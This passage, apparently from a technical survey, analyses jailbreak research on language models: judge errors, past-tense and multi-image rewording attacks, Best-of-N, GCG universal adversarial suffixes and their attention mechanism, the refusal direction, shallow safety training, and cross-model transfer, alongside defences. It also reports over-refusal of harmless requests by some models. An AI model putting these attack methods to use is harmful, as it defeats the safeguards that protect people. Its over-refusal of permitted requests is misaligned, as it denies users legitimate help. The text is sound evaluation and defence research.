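All these calculations assume that a recorded failure is a real one. Repeated sampling makes that assumption risky, because every extra response is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a model that never fails still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 runs. If the model fails once in 1,000 runs, about ten of every eleven flags will be wrong.

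Actual judges can be much worse than that. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested five candidate judges for a draft jailbreak benchmark. The one they chose wrongly passed 17.1% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. With that false-flag rate, a judge would flag at least one of ten safe responses 97% of the time if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that misgrades one kind of response tends to misgrade it again. Another candidate flagged only 1.3% of safe responses but missed 84.8% of the violations. Goel and colleagues expect their grading method to compensate for the noise when they compare whole systems, but someone with a single finding can't rely on that.

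*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three language models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful response reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts.

Best-of-N is especially prone to false flags because it stops at the first apparent success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues' own figures are less open to this objection because people reviewed the flagged responses.

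Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, dealt with the problem by judging apparent jailbreaks twice. The June 2026 study, which Franco later extended, covers automated attacks on three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) using 7,826 harmful requests. During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reread each flagged response, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four found it harmful.

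About 47% of the 6,840 flagged responses survived, with the share ranging from 15.5% to 93.8% depending on the model and the attack method. An earlier panel of three had worked poorly because one judge confirmed almost everything. The new judges still disagree quite a lot. Four of them rated between 58% and 67% of the flagged responses harmful, and the fifth only 20%. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate whatever the number of votes required. Of the other two models, Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but stronger if three or more are required.

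The panel reread stored responses, and nobody ran the prompts again. A confirmed success therefore shows only that the model produced a harmful response once, and θ(*p*) is as uncertain as before. The panel also could not recover failures that the first scorer had missed. Franco read a small sample of the responses that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a cautious remark but then supplied the harmful content, so a checker who reads only the opening lines will misjudge them.

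### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

To learn how a model handles similar prompts, a tester has to change the original prompt in ways that should not affect the correct output. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, made this a standard procedure called an "invariance test". The tester counts any change in the output as a failure. For example, a program that rates airline reviews as positive or negative should not change its rating because the review mentions a different city.

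A tester can reword a jailbreak prompt and see whether it still works, or reword a request that the model refuses and see whether the model still refuses. Both tests depend on deciding which changes should not matter, and this is often debatable.

The study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded requests that models refuse into the past tense. A model that refuses the direct request ought to withhold the same details from the historical one, because instructions are just as usable in the past tense. The rewording arguably changes the meaning, since a question about how people once did something may be ordinary historical curiosity, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more benign.

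With 20 attempts per request, rewording in the future tense succeeded against GPT-4o for 61% of requests, compared with 88% for the past tense. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 5% and 53%. GPT-4o's weakness therefore extended to both tenses, while Claude's was mostly confined to the past. The set *V* that describes the weakness differs between the two models, even though past-tense rewording exposed it in both.

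Each of the 20 attempts used a new rewording and a new response. The rise from 57% after one attempt to 88% after 20 therefore combines the effects of rewording and resampling, and the figures don't show how much of it would have come from repeating a single past-tense question.

The fine-tuning fix used 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary conversations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the results on 50 other requests:

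| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success rate | Refusals of borderline but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo had not seen in training, so the model had learned something more general than 50 refusals. But all the reworded test prompts were in the past tense, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle other kinds of rewording.

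### The same content in a different structure

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from wording to structure. It pairs each input with another that has the same core meaning and is equally harmful, for example by translating it, splitting one message into several, or putting part of the text into an image. A system is safe under a given change if, whenever it responds safely to either input in a pair, it also responds safely to the other. This standard is demanding because a single mismatched pair shows that a system fails it.

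To keep the research manageable, the study covers only attacks that people can explain and that work on several models and for many harmful goals. This excludes attacks such as gibberish strings, as well as attacks that greatly change the prompt's meaning, which would make it hard to tell what caused a difference in the response.

They built two collections of harmful prompts. The first has 4,136 instructions, each in six versions that combine one of two formats (a single message or several) with one of three languages or codes for the response. Undisguised requests had hardly ever worked in early trials, so all these prompts hide the harmful words behind substitutes. The second collection has 500 instructions in 13 versions, some as text and some partly or wholly as images. An attack counted as successful if at least one of its runs scored above zero, however low the score.

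On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as a single message and 24.1% when the same content was spread over several messages. Comparing individual attacks shows a larger difference. Of those that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message.

Some of that disagreement is bound to be chance. Suppose that an attack has a 20% chance of success in both versions and the tester tries each version once. Among the attacks that succeed at all, 44% will work only as a single message, another 44% only as several, and 11% both ways. A mismatch in one pair is therefore weak evidence that structure made the difference. Chance would produce about equal numbers in each direction, however, and the figures for Opus are lopsided. (They are also a bit uncertain, with standard errors of three to seven percentage points on that model's success rates.)

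Images made a much bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced harmful responses to about 1% of the plain-text requests and 0% to 1% of requests with the harmful phrase in a single image, but the rate rose to 25% when the phrase was split across several images. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate fell from 72% with one plain image to 30% with several. A developer who tested only one of these formats would have learned very little about the other.

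A low attack success rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the question. When Broomfield and colleagues put Welsh or Tamil instructions into images, the models properly understood only 2.83% of them, compared with 44.82% of the same kind of instructions as text. Most of the attacks failed, but that isn't evidence of good safeguards. Refusals can mislead too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless requests in unusual image formats, and it may have been reacting more to the format than to the content. A rewording test should therefore include harmless requests in the same form, to check that the model can understand them and is willing to answer.

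The proposed defence uses the same idea in reverse. Before answering, a model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction. If it refuses the plain version, the system returns that refusal, and otherwise it answers the original. This cut the success rate of the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, but raised wrongful refusals from 13% to 17%. A competing guardrail cut the success rate to 7% but wrongly refused 42% of harmless requests. The result suggests that GPT-4o could usually recognise these requests as harmful once they were in a familiar form. However, it covers only two attacks on one model, and the defence depends on the model recovering the plain meaning.

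### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Results like these may instead come from rigid scoring. A reworded prompt may lead the model to phrase the same answer differently, and the scoring rule may then count it as a different answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this on ordinary questions with known answers, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 wordings of the instructions.

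On one science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings when a fixed rule extracted the answer. When a language model judged whether the answer was right, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point, and the ranking of models became more consistent. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring.

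In their human check, though, people marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings, and the verdict was the same every time for only 73% of the questions. On the hardest science questions it was 52%. The average can stay almost constant while individual questions switch between right and wrong, because the switches cancel out. These switches matter little to an evaluator who wants a benchmark score, but somebody investigating one failed prompt has to account for them.

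The study measured accuracy, and refusals may behave differently. The past-tense experiments offer a partial check, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion used three judges. For GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 13% for direct requests to 73% after 20 past-tense attempts when scored by a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases. It rose from 1% to 88% under one language-model judge and from 1% to 65% under the other. The size of the effect depends a lot on the scoring, but it was large under all three judges, so scoring alone is unlikely to explain it.

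### Two findings compared

Repeating a prompt and rewording it can lead to opposite conclusions. In this invented example, two reports each describe one prompt that produced a harmful response. For each report, a tester runs the original prompt ten more times, then runs 50 rewordings once each. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals.

| | Failures in 10 repeats | 95% interval | Failures in 50 rewordings | 95% interval |
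|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 10 | 69% to 100% | 1 | 0.1% to 11% |
| Finding B | 2 | 3% to 56% | 20 | 26% to 55% |

Finding A largely disappears when the wording changes, so as far as this test goes it's an isolated failure, though it looks more alarming at first because anybody can reproduce it on demand. Finding B's rewordings failed at least as often as the original prompt, so the reported prompt was just the first one the reporter happened to find among many that can trigger the failure. Because Finding B is hard to reproduce, a busy engineer might dismiss it after three clean runs.

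B is the broader weakness. The two intervals for the rewordings don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Someone who tried five rewordings at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure with A and about a 92% chance with B.

The intervals are valid only if the 50 rewordings are independent draws from a set *V* that the tester described in advance. If one model wrote them all and most are near-copies, the real uncertainty is larger. The tester also needs a comparison set, since the plain request might fail 40% of the time as well.

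Running each rewording once also can't show whether all 50 fail 40% of the time or 20 of them always fail. Running a few of the failures and a few of the successes ten times each would distinguish these cases. If 20 always fail, the tester could look for what they have in common and perhaps describe *V* more narrowly.

A can still do harm, because a prompt that works every time is useful to anyone who has a copy. How urgently to deal with it is a separate question from how broad the weakness is.

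### Testing the method as well as the prompt

Finding A can be much broader than it looks if the prompt came from an automated search. Changing one word may stop the prompt from working, and 49 of the 50 rewordings don't trigger the failure, so the tester files it as isolated. But an attacker can run the search again and find another working prompt within minutes, even if it is just as fragile as the first.

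A prompt can fail to reproduce a result on most repeats even when altered versions of the same request often succeed. In the Best-of-N study, Hughes and colleagues resent each successful altered prompt 100 times at temperature one. On average, these prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature zero, most worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. The researchers found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the requests, and the models could not tell successful prompts from unsuccessful ones. Someone who received one of the Gemini prompts could easily have run it several times, seen only refusals and moved on. Yet within 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 50% of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% of those to GPT-4o.

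The prompt and the method therefore need separate tests, each with its own *V*. The *V* for the prompt contains rewordings of it, while the *V* for the method contains whatever the method produces when it starts over, first on the same request and then on requests not used to develop it. The tester fixes the number of attempts beforehand and records how many each success took. If ten fresh searches produce nine new working prompts, the method's success rate with that number of attempts is between 56% and nearly 100%, even if each of the nine is fragile. If they produce none, the rate is probably below 26%, and the original prompt looks much more like a lucky find.

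This requires the reporter to share the method, or at least run it again, but many reports contain only a prompt and a screenshot. The method can also be a person writing verse rather than a program, as with the password poem. The equivalent test is then to ask for more poems, both for the same request and for others. Bisconti and colleagues' set of 20 poems comes close to that. Rewording one poem that worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been weak evidence of whether the same person could write another.

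## Universal suffixes: one string that works on many requests

A tester can also keep the attack fixed and change the request. Suppose an adversarial suffix gets a model to explain how to pick a lock. The tester adds the same suffix to a hundred other requests that the model normally refuses, on subjects such as fraud, malware and weapons. The set *V* is then those hundred requests with the suffix, and the comparison set is the same requests without it. If most of the hundred succeed, the weakness can't be specific to requests about locks.

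### From photographs to sentences

Image classifiers provided early examples of such attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern *v* that would change a classifier's label for almost any photograph. Writing *k*(*x*) for the label of photograph *x*, they wanted

*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) for most *x*,

with *v* small enough that people would hardly notice it. Their program worked through a set of photographs. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a label, the program added the smallest further change that would, then reduced the result to the permitted size. They built patterns from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. Across six classifiers, a single pattern changed between 78% and 94% of the labels.

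In one classifier, a random pattern changed about 10% of the labels, while a universal pattern of the same size changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each photograph, the smallest change that alters the label points toward the nearest border between labels. When they collected these directions for many photographs, most of them lay in a small number of dimensions. If the directions had been unrelated from one photograph to the next, no single pattern could have done much better than a random one. A pattern drawn at random from the 100 main dimensions, with no further searching, changed 38% of the labels on new photographs.

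So the classifier's decision boundaries had a shared shape that many patterns could exploit. Running the program on the same photographs in a different order produced a very different pattern that also worked. Retraining one classifier on ten known patterns cut the success rate of a newly built pattern only from 94% to 76%, and repeating the procedure didn't reduce it further.

Text is harder to attack in this way because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, therefore searched for a short sequence of words *t* that would push a model *f* towards a chosen wrong answer *y* on any input *x*. The search minimises

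the average over *x* of *L*(*y*, *f*(*t*; *x*)),

where the loss *L* is small when the model gives the wrong answer.

One model that Wallace and colleagues attacked read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. When they put one common negative word in front of the second sentence, the model labeled 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow as contradictions. The training data had a known bias that linked such words with contradiction, which explains the result. An attack made for a single input could not have shown this so clearly. Wallace and colleagues argue that attacks that ignore the input are useful because they reveal general patterns in what a model has learned.

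### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to chat models trained to refuse. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), does not search for a suffix that produces some particular harmful text. It searches for one that makes the response open with a phrase agreeing to the request. For a request *x*, a suffix *s* and an agreeing phrase *a*, the loss is

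*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*a* | *x*, *s*),

so a lower loss means that the phrase is more likely. The reasoning is that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to comply.

The search replaces one token of the suffix at a time. Trying every replacement would take too long, so the program makes a shortlist using the model's gradients, which estimate how each replacement would affect the loss. It then measures the loss exactly for a sample of the shortlist, keeps the best replacement, and repeats. For a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own agreeing phrase. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so an attacker can run the search directly only on models whose weights they have.

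Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2, suffixes optimised for a single request had worked only 56% of the time, even though each was tested on the request it was fitted to. Perhaps optimising on many requests together steers the search away from accidents of one wording and towards something the requests have in common.

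A poor search can hide this kind of weakness. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in the suffix before looking for replacements. It reached 35% in the same test on Llama 2. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have thought the weakness was much narrower than it was.

### Suffixes made for a single request

GCG can build universality into the search, but it often appears without that. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They had optimised each on one request only. They tried every suffix on 741 requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, or about 15 of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. (The 1,200 came from 300 runs of the search, with strings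 from intermediate steps included, so many are close relatives and the number overstates the independent evidence.)

Those searches did not reward success on any other request. A suffix reported for one request is therefore quite likely to work on a few more, though a small test could easily miss this. If a suffix works on 2% of requests, a test on 20 requests will show no successes about two-thirds of the time.

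### The last tokens before the answer

To find out what the stronger suffixes have in common, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how information moves inside the model. Chat software wraps each message in a template, and the last few template tokens mark where the answer begins. Information from earlier tokens can reach a later token's representation only through attention. A suffix can therefore affect the answer indirectly, by acting on the template tokens, or directly, by acting on the answer tokens as the model produces them.

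Attention knockout tests whether a jailbreak depends on a particular connection between groups of tokens. The experimenter sets the attention from one group to another to zero, runs the prompt again, and checks whether the jailbreak still works. In a test of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all failed when the connection from the suffix to the template tokens was blocked. Blocking the other connections only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

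GCG suffixes are built to make the model begin with an agreeing phrase, but they evidently do more than that. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the phrase into the start of the answer themselves, to check whether closing the route had blocked attacks only by removing it. When they closed the route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching to try to restore a jailbreak instead of breaking one. They took 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request with different suffixes, one that had worked and one that had not. They recorded what the template tokens received through attention in the successful run and copied it into the failed run, which made the failed attack succeed in most cases. Together, the two experiments indicate that this route is nearly always necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient.

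They then measured how much of the information comes from the suffix. In each layer of the model, attention adds a vector *Y* to the representation of the last template token. *Y* is a sum of contributions *Y*ᵢ, one from each token that it attends to. The dominance score of a group of tokens *T* is

*D*(*T*) = (sum of *Y*ᵢ over *T*) · *Y* / |*Y*|².

The score is high when the group's contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The scores of all the tokens add to one. If the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes, the total is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 0.25.

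GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than one and a half times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, while the request's own score fell sharply. More universal suffixes also tended to score higher. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in one of the later layers and the share of requests on which the suffix worked was 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.62. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the correlation was 0.62. The relationship held when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attempts that the model had refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

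A correlation of 0.55 leaves a lot unexplained and doesn't establish a cause. Better evidence of a cause comes from an experiment in which the search for suffixes also rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix. In Gemma 2, this change raised the average share of requests that a suffix made for one request worked on from 11% to 21%. The average rose from 2% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35% to 39% in Qwen 2.5.

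A suffix that dominates the template tokens can work on many requests because those tokens are where the model gathers what it needs to begin its answer. If the suffix supplies most of that information, the request makes little difference to how the answer begins. The answer can still be on topic because its own tokens can attend to the request directly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some independent support. It found that signs of a model's judgement about harm are far clearer at the template tokens than at the answer tokens, even when the experimenters insert template tokens partway through the answer. A suffix that dominates the template tokens therefore interferes where that judgement is most visible.

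If so, weakening the dominance should stop many different suffixes at once. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength. This does not require knowing which part of the text is the suffix. They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts for each model, chosen so that 60% would succeed without the defence. The success rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen 2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points at most.

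This is close to a common repair as defined earlier, because one change, not tailored to any particular suffix, removed most of the failures. But some failures remained, and the suffixes came from searches against the undefended models. A new search against the repaired model might find strings that work in some other way.

### The refusal direction

Dominance shows how much the suffix contributes but not what the contribution does to the model's decision. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to measure that. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation at a template token after request *x*. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

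*r* = (mean of *h*(*x*) over harmful requests) − (mean of *h*(*x*) over harmless requests).

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate refusal direction for every layer and every template token after the request, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other requests.

In tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing a single direction from a model's activations stopped most of its refusals. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

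They also studied one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. Without the suffix, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length made little difference. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. One suffix is limited evidence, but Ben-Tov and colleagues later saw the same pattern with many more.

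Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger as easily as refusal. They also cite earlier work in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which seems to conflict with their own result. Later research reviewed in *Minionese* (2026) may resolve this conflict. It separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and finds that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *Minionese* also describes evidence that whole families of directions can control refusal, so the single direction is better treated as a useful measurement than as a full account. Researchers still compute it in much the same way, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

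### Vulnerable requests and strong suffixes

A suffix may work on a request because the suffix is strong or because the model was barely inclined to refuse, and a handful of examples is too few to tell which. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues collected enough data to separate the two, using four open models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B). For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes. Pairing every suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for gave 990,000 pairs per model.

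In a grid with requests as rows and suffixes as columns, the successes formed horizontal bands for requests on which many suffixes worked and vertical bands for suffixes that worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

To measure these effects, Ball and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form, for request *i* and suffix *j*,

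log(odds of success) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A*ᵢ + *b*₂*P*ᵢⱼ + *b*₃*O*ᵢⱼ + (products of *A*, *P* and *O*) + *u*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ.

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. *A* measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. *P*, the push, is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction, and *O* is how far it moves the activation in all other directions. The term *u* gives each request its own baseline, because some requests are more vulnerable than others whatever the suffix. The term *w* does the same for each suffix, and includes a part shared by the 100 suffixes made for the same request.

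Without those baselines, the regression would treat the 990,000 pairs as independent, even though each request appears in 9,900 of them. A few easy requests could then make an irrelevant property look important. The products of *A*, *P* and *O* capture interactions, such as whether a given push has more effect on requests that the model refuses only weakly. These interactions were small compared with the main effects.

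With the other measures at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen, 32 in Vicuna, 37 in Llama 2 and 3 in Llama 3.2. In Qwen, a pair with a 1% chance of success would rise to about 18%. The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which helped the attack in two models and hindered it in the other two.

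The models differ in how much the three measures explain:

| Model | Variance explained by the three measures and their products | Variance explained when the baselines for requests and suffixes are included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 69% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 83% |
| Vicuna 13B | 50% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19% | 66% |

In Llama 3.2, then, success depended mostly on something about particular requests and suffixes that none of the measures captured.

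A separate regression tested whether a suffix made for one request, such as a request about fraud, works mainly on other requests with similar meaning. Similarity between the two requests mattered little, explaining at most 4.8% of the variance in any model and almost none in Vicuna. Test sets usually sort requests by subject, but closeness of subject to the original request is a poor guide to where else a suffix will work, which affects how an evaluator should describe the failure region.

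The push is a slightly awkward predictor because if the refusal direction tracks whether a model is about to refuse, it isn't very surprising that suffixes which move the model away from it produce fewer refusals. Intervening on the push is a better test, but the results are modest. Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, at six strengths. The best raised the share of successful pairs from 1.4% to 2.1%, and two lowered it. The push probably matters, but making it larger does not reliably make a suffix more universal.

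### Safety training and the opening words

Refusals of requests as different as fraud, malware and weapons share their opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with one of two stock phrases.

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. For each token of a harmful answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product,

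*p*(whole answer | request) = *p*(first token | request) × *p*(the rest | request, first token),

so training can make the whole answer very unlikely by reducing the first factor and leaving the second almost untouched.

Two experiments by Qi and colleagues show that the opening of an answer strongly affects whether the answer is harmful. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. Starting its answers with a refusal phrase reduced that to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When the researchers started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

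The cause seems to lie in the training examples, because people don't naturally write ones in which an assistant begins to help and then refuses. In later training, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalizes what the model would write after such an opening.

GCG's loss rewards a response that opens by agreeing, and the opening is where this kind of training has its effect. A string that displaces the usual opening therefore has a good chance of working on otherwise unrelated requests. On this account, one would expect universal suffixes because training instilled the same habit across all subjects.

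If this account is right, deeper training should weaken the suffixes. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary conversations. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

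After the fine-tuning, supplying only the first five harmful tokens of the answer worked 3% of the time, down from 42%, but suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time. Shallow training therefore can't be the whole explanation for suffixes. This is consistent with the knockout experiments, in which the suffix still mattered after the agreeing phrase was in place.

Standard training still had the problem in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer in three models. A staged training method suppressed the tokens between the 20th and 100th 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

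### How much universality proves

When one string works on 84 of 100 unseen requests, something common to the requests, or to the way the model handles them, must be responsible. Even if the string had a 50% chance of working on each request for an unrelated reason, a result that high would occur by luck less than once in a billion tries.

The inference is much weaker for the suffixes that work on 2% of requests. Ball and colleagues' grids show that many suffixes work on some of the same requests. A weak suffix may work only on requests that the model hardly refuses anyway, in which case its success tells us more about those requests than about the suffix. A tester can check this by trying several unrelated suffixes on the same set of requests. If the model complies with the same few requests each time, the weakness is mostly in how it handles those requests.

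Success rates also depend heavily on the model and the test. Arditi and colleagues list results for a multi-request version of GCG on 159 harmful requests. These tests used a different judge from the original study and each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The attack succeeded 20% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported for the same model. The rate was 9% on Llama 2 13B and 6% on the 70B version, but 73% on Qwen 7B and 76% on Qwen 14B, so larger models are not always more resistant.

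The mechanism has been tested on a narrower range of models than the attack. The knockout experiments used a model with two billion parameters, and the largest model Ball and colleagues tested had 13 billion. There is good evidence that these suffixes share a mechanism in those models, but for other models this is a reasonable guess that would need to be checked.

### Newer and larger systems

Small open models were still vulnerable in late 2026. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised one suffix on 22 requests, each from a different category, and tested it on 22 new ones. The suffix produced harmful answers to 13 of the new requests in Qwen3 1.7B and 7 in Gemma 2 2B. With so few requests, the 95% intervals are wide, at 36% to 79% for Qwen3 and 14% to 55% for Gemma 2. None of Qwen3's 22 answers contained a stock refusal phrase, so a judge that looked only for such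 phrases would have reported a 100% success rate. Suffixes did much worse on slightly larger models of the same families, but this result measures transfer, because the suffixes had not been optimised for those models.

Defences have improved as well. *Snare* (2026) describes TrapSuffix, a defence that changes the loss the search tries to lower. GCG never succeeded against it, even when adapted to the defence and given four times as many steps, although the loss kept falling slowly. A search with a different objective might do better, so GCG's failure does not show that the model has no universal suffix.

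Evidence on the leading closed systems is mostly indirect. GCG needs a model's weights, which the developers of these systems keep private, so outside researchers tend to use suffixes optimised on open models. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), for instance, tested closed models with suffixes optimised on Vicuna, a 2023 model. If such a suffix fails, one optimised for the closed model itself might still succeed. Human testers do find universal jailbreaks in such systems, but these are not necessarily suffixes.

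Closed systems may also be harder to attack this way because they often include safeguard classifiers, which the models in the experiments on dominance and the refusal direction did not have. There is no obvious reason why a string that dominates one model's template tokens would affect a separate classifier that reads the same request, so an attacker would probably need a suffix that defeats both. Whether such suffixes exist for today's leading systems is an open question. Their developers can best answer it because they can run the search on their own weights.

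## Transfer from one model to another

An adversarial suffix from an open model sometimes works on a closed one as well. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, recount an early case in which suffixes developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. People often take such results as proof of a systemic weakness. The argument has three steps:

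1. Somebody developed the attack on model A, without using model B.
2. The attack works on B more often than the bare request does.
3. The best explanation is a weakness that A and B share.

A tester can check steps 1 and 2, which are factual claims. Step 3 is an inference that fails if either claim is false.

### Weak targets, lucky attacks and bad judges

Step 2 is easy to skip. If B answers 30 of 100 harmful requests without a suffix and 32 with one, someone who skips it could report a 32% transfer rate for a suffix that had almost no effect.

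Cai and colleagues' own experiments show how this can happen. They made jailbreaks for three large models and tried them on six small ones, with 125 million to one billion parameters. The small models gave unsafe responses to a good share of the jailbreaks and to almost none of the harmless instructions used for comparison. That comparison suits their purpose of running a small model first as a low-compute alarm for the large one. It doesn't establish step 2, because a model that small may also answer the harmful request without a jailbreak. To deal with this, Ball and colleagues excluded from their transfer plots any request that the target answered without a suffix. Even then, one run per request isn't enough to show that B reliably refuses it.

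Selection can undermine step 1. Suppose somebody develops 200 suffixes on A, and each has a 1% chance of working on B because of a quirk of B. The chance that at least one works is 87%. Anyone who reports only the one that worked has used B to choose it, even if they developed all 200 without it. They should report the results for all 200 or test the one that worked on a third model.

Judge errors are a subtler problem, because the same judge usually scores both models. If it misclassifies garbled but harmless answers as harmful, it will record a success on both A and B, even though the models may share no weakness. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a jailbreak, which greatly overstated transfer.

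### Twenty models, 380 pairs

Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from applying 33 jailbreak strategies, including role play, encodings and suffixes, to 313 harmful requests.

Angell and colleagues studied 20 models, which make 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, they tested whether a prompt's strength on the source (the mean score of its ten responses) predicted its success on the target (a best score of at least 0.5). They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the AUROCs for the two directions between each pair of models.

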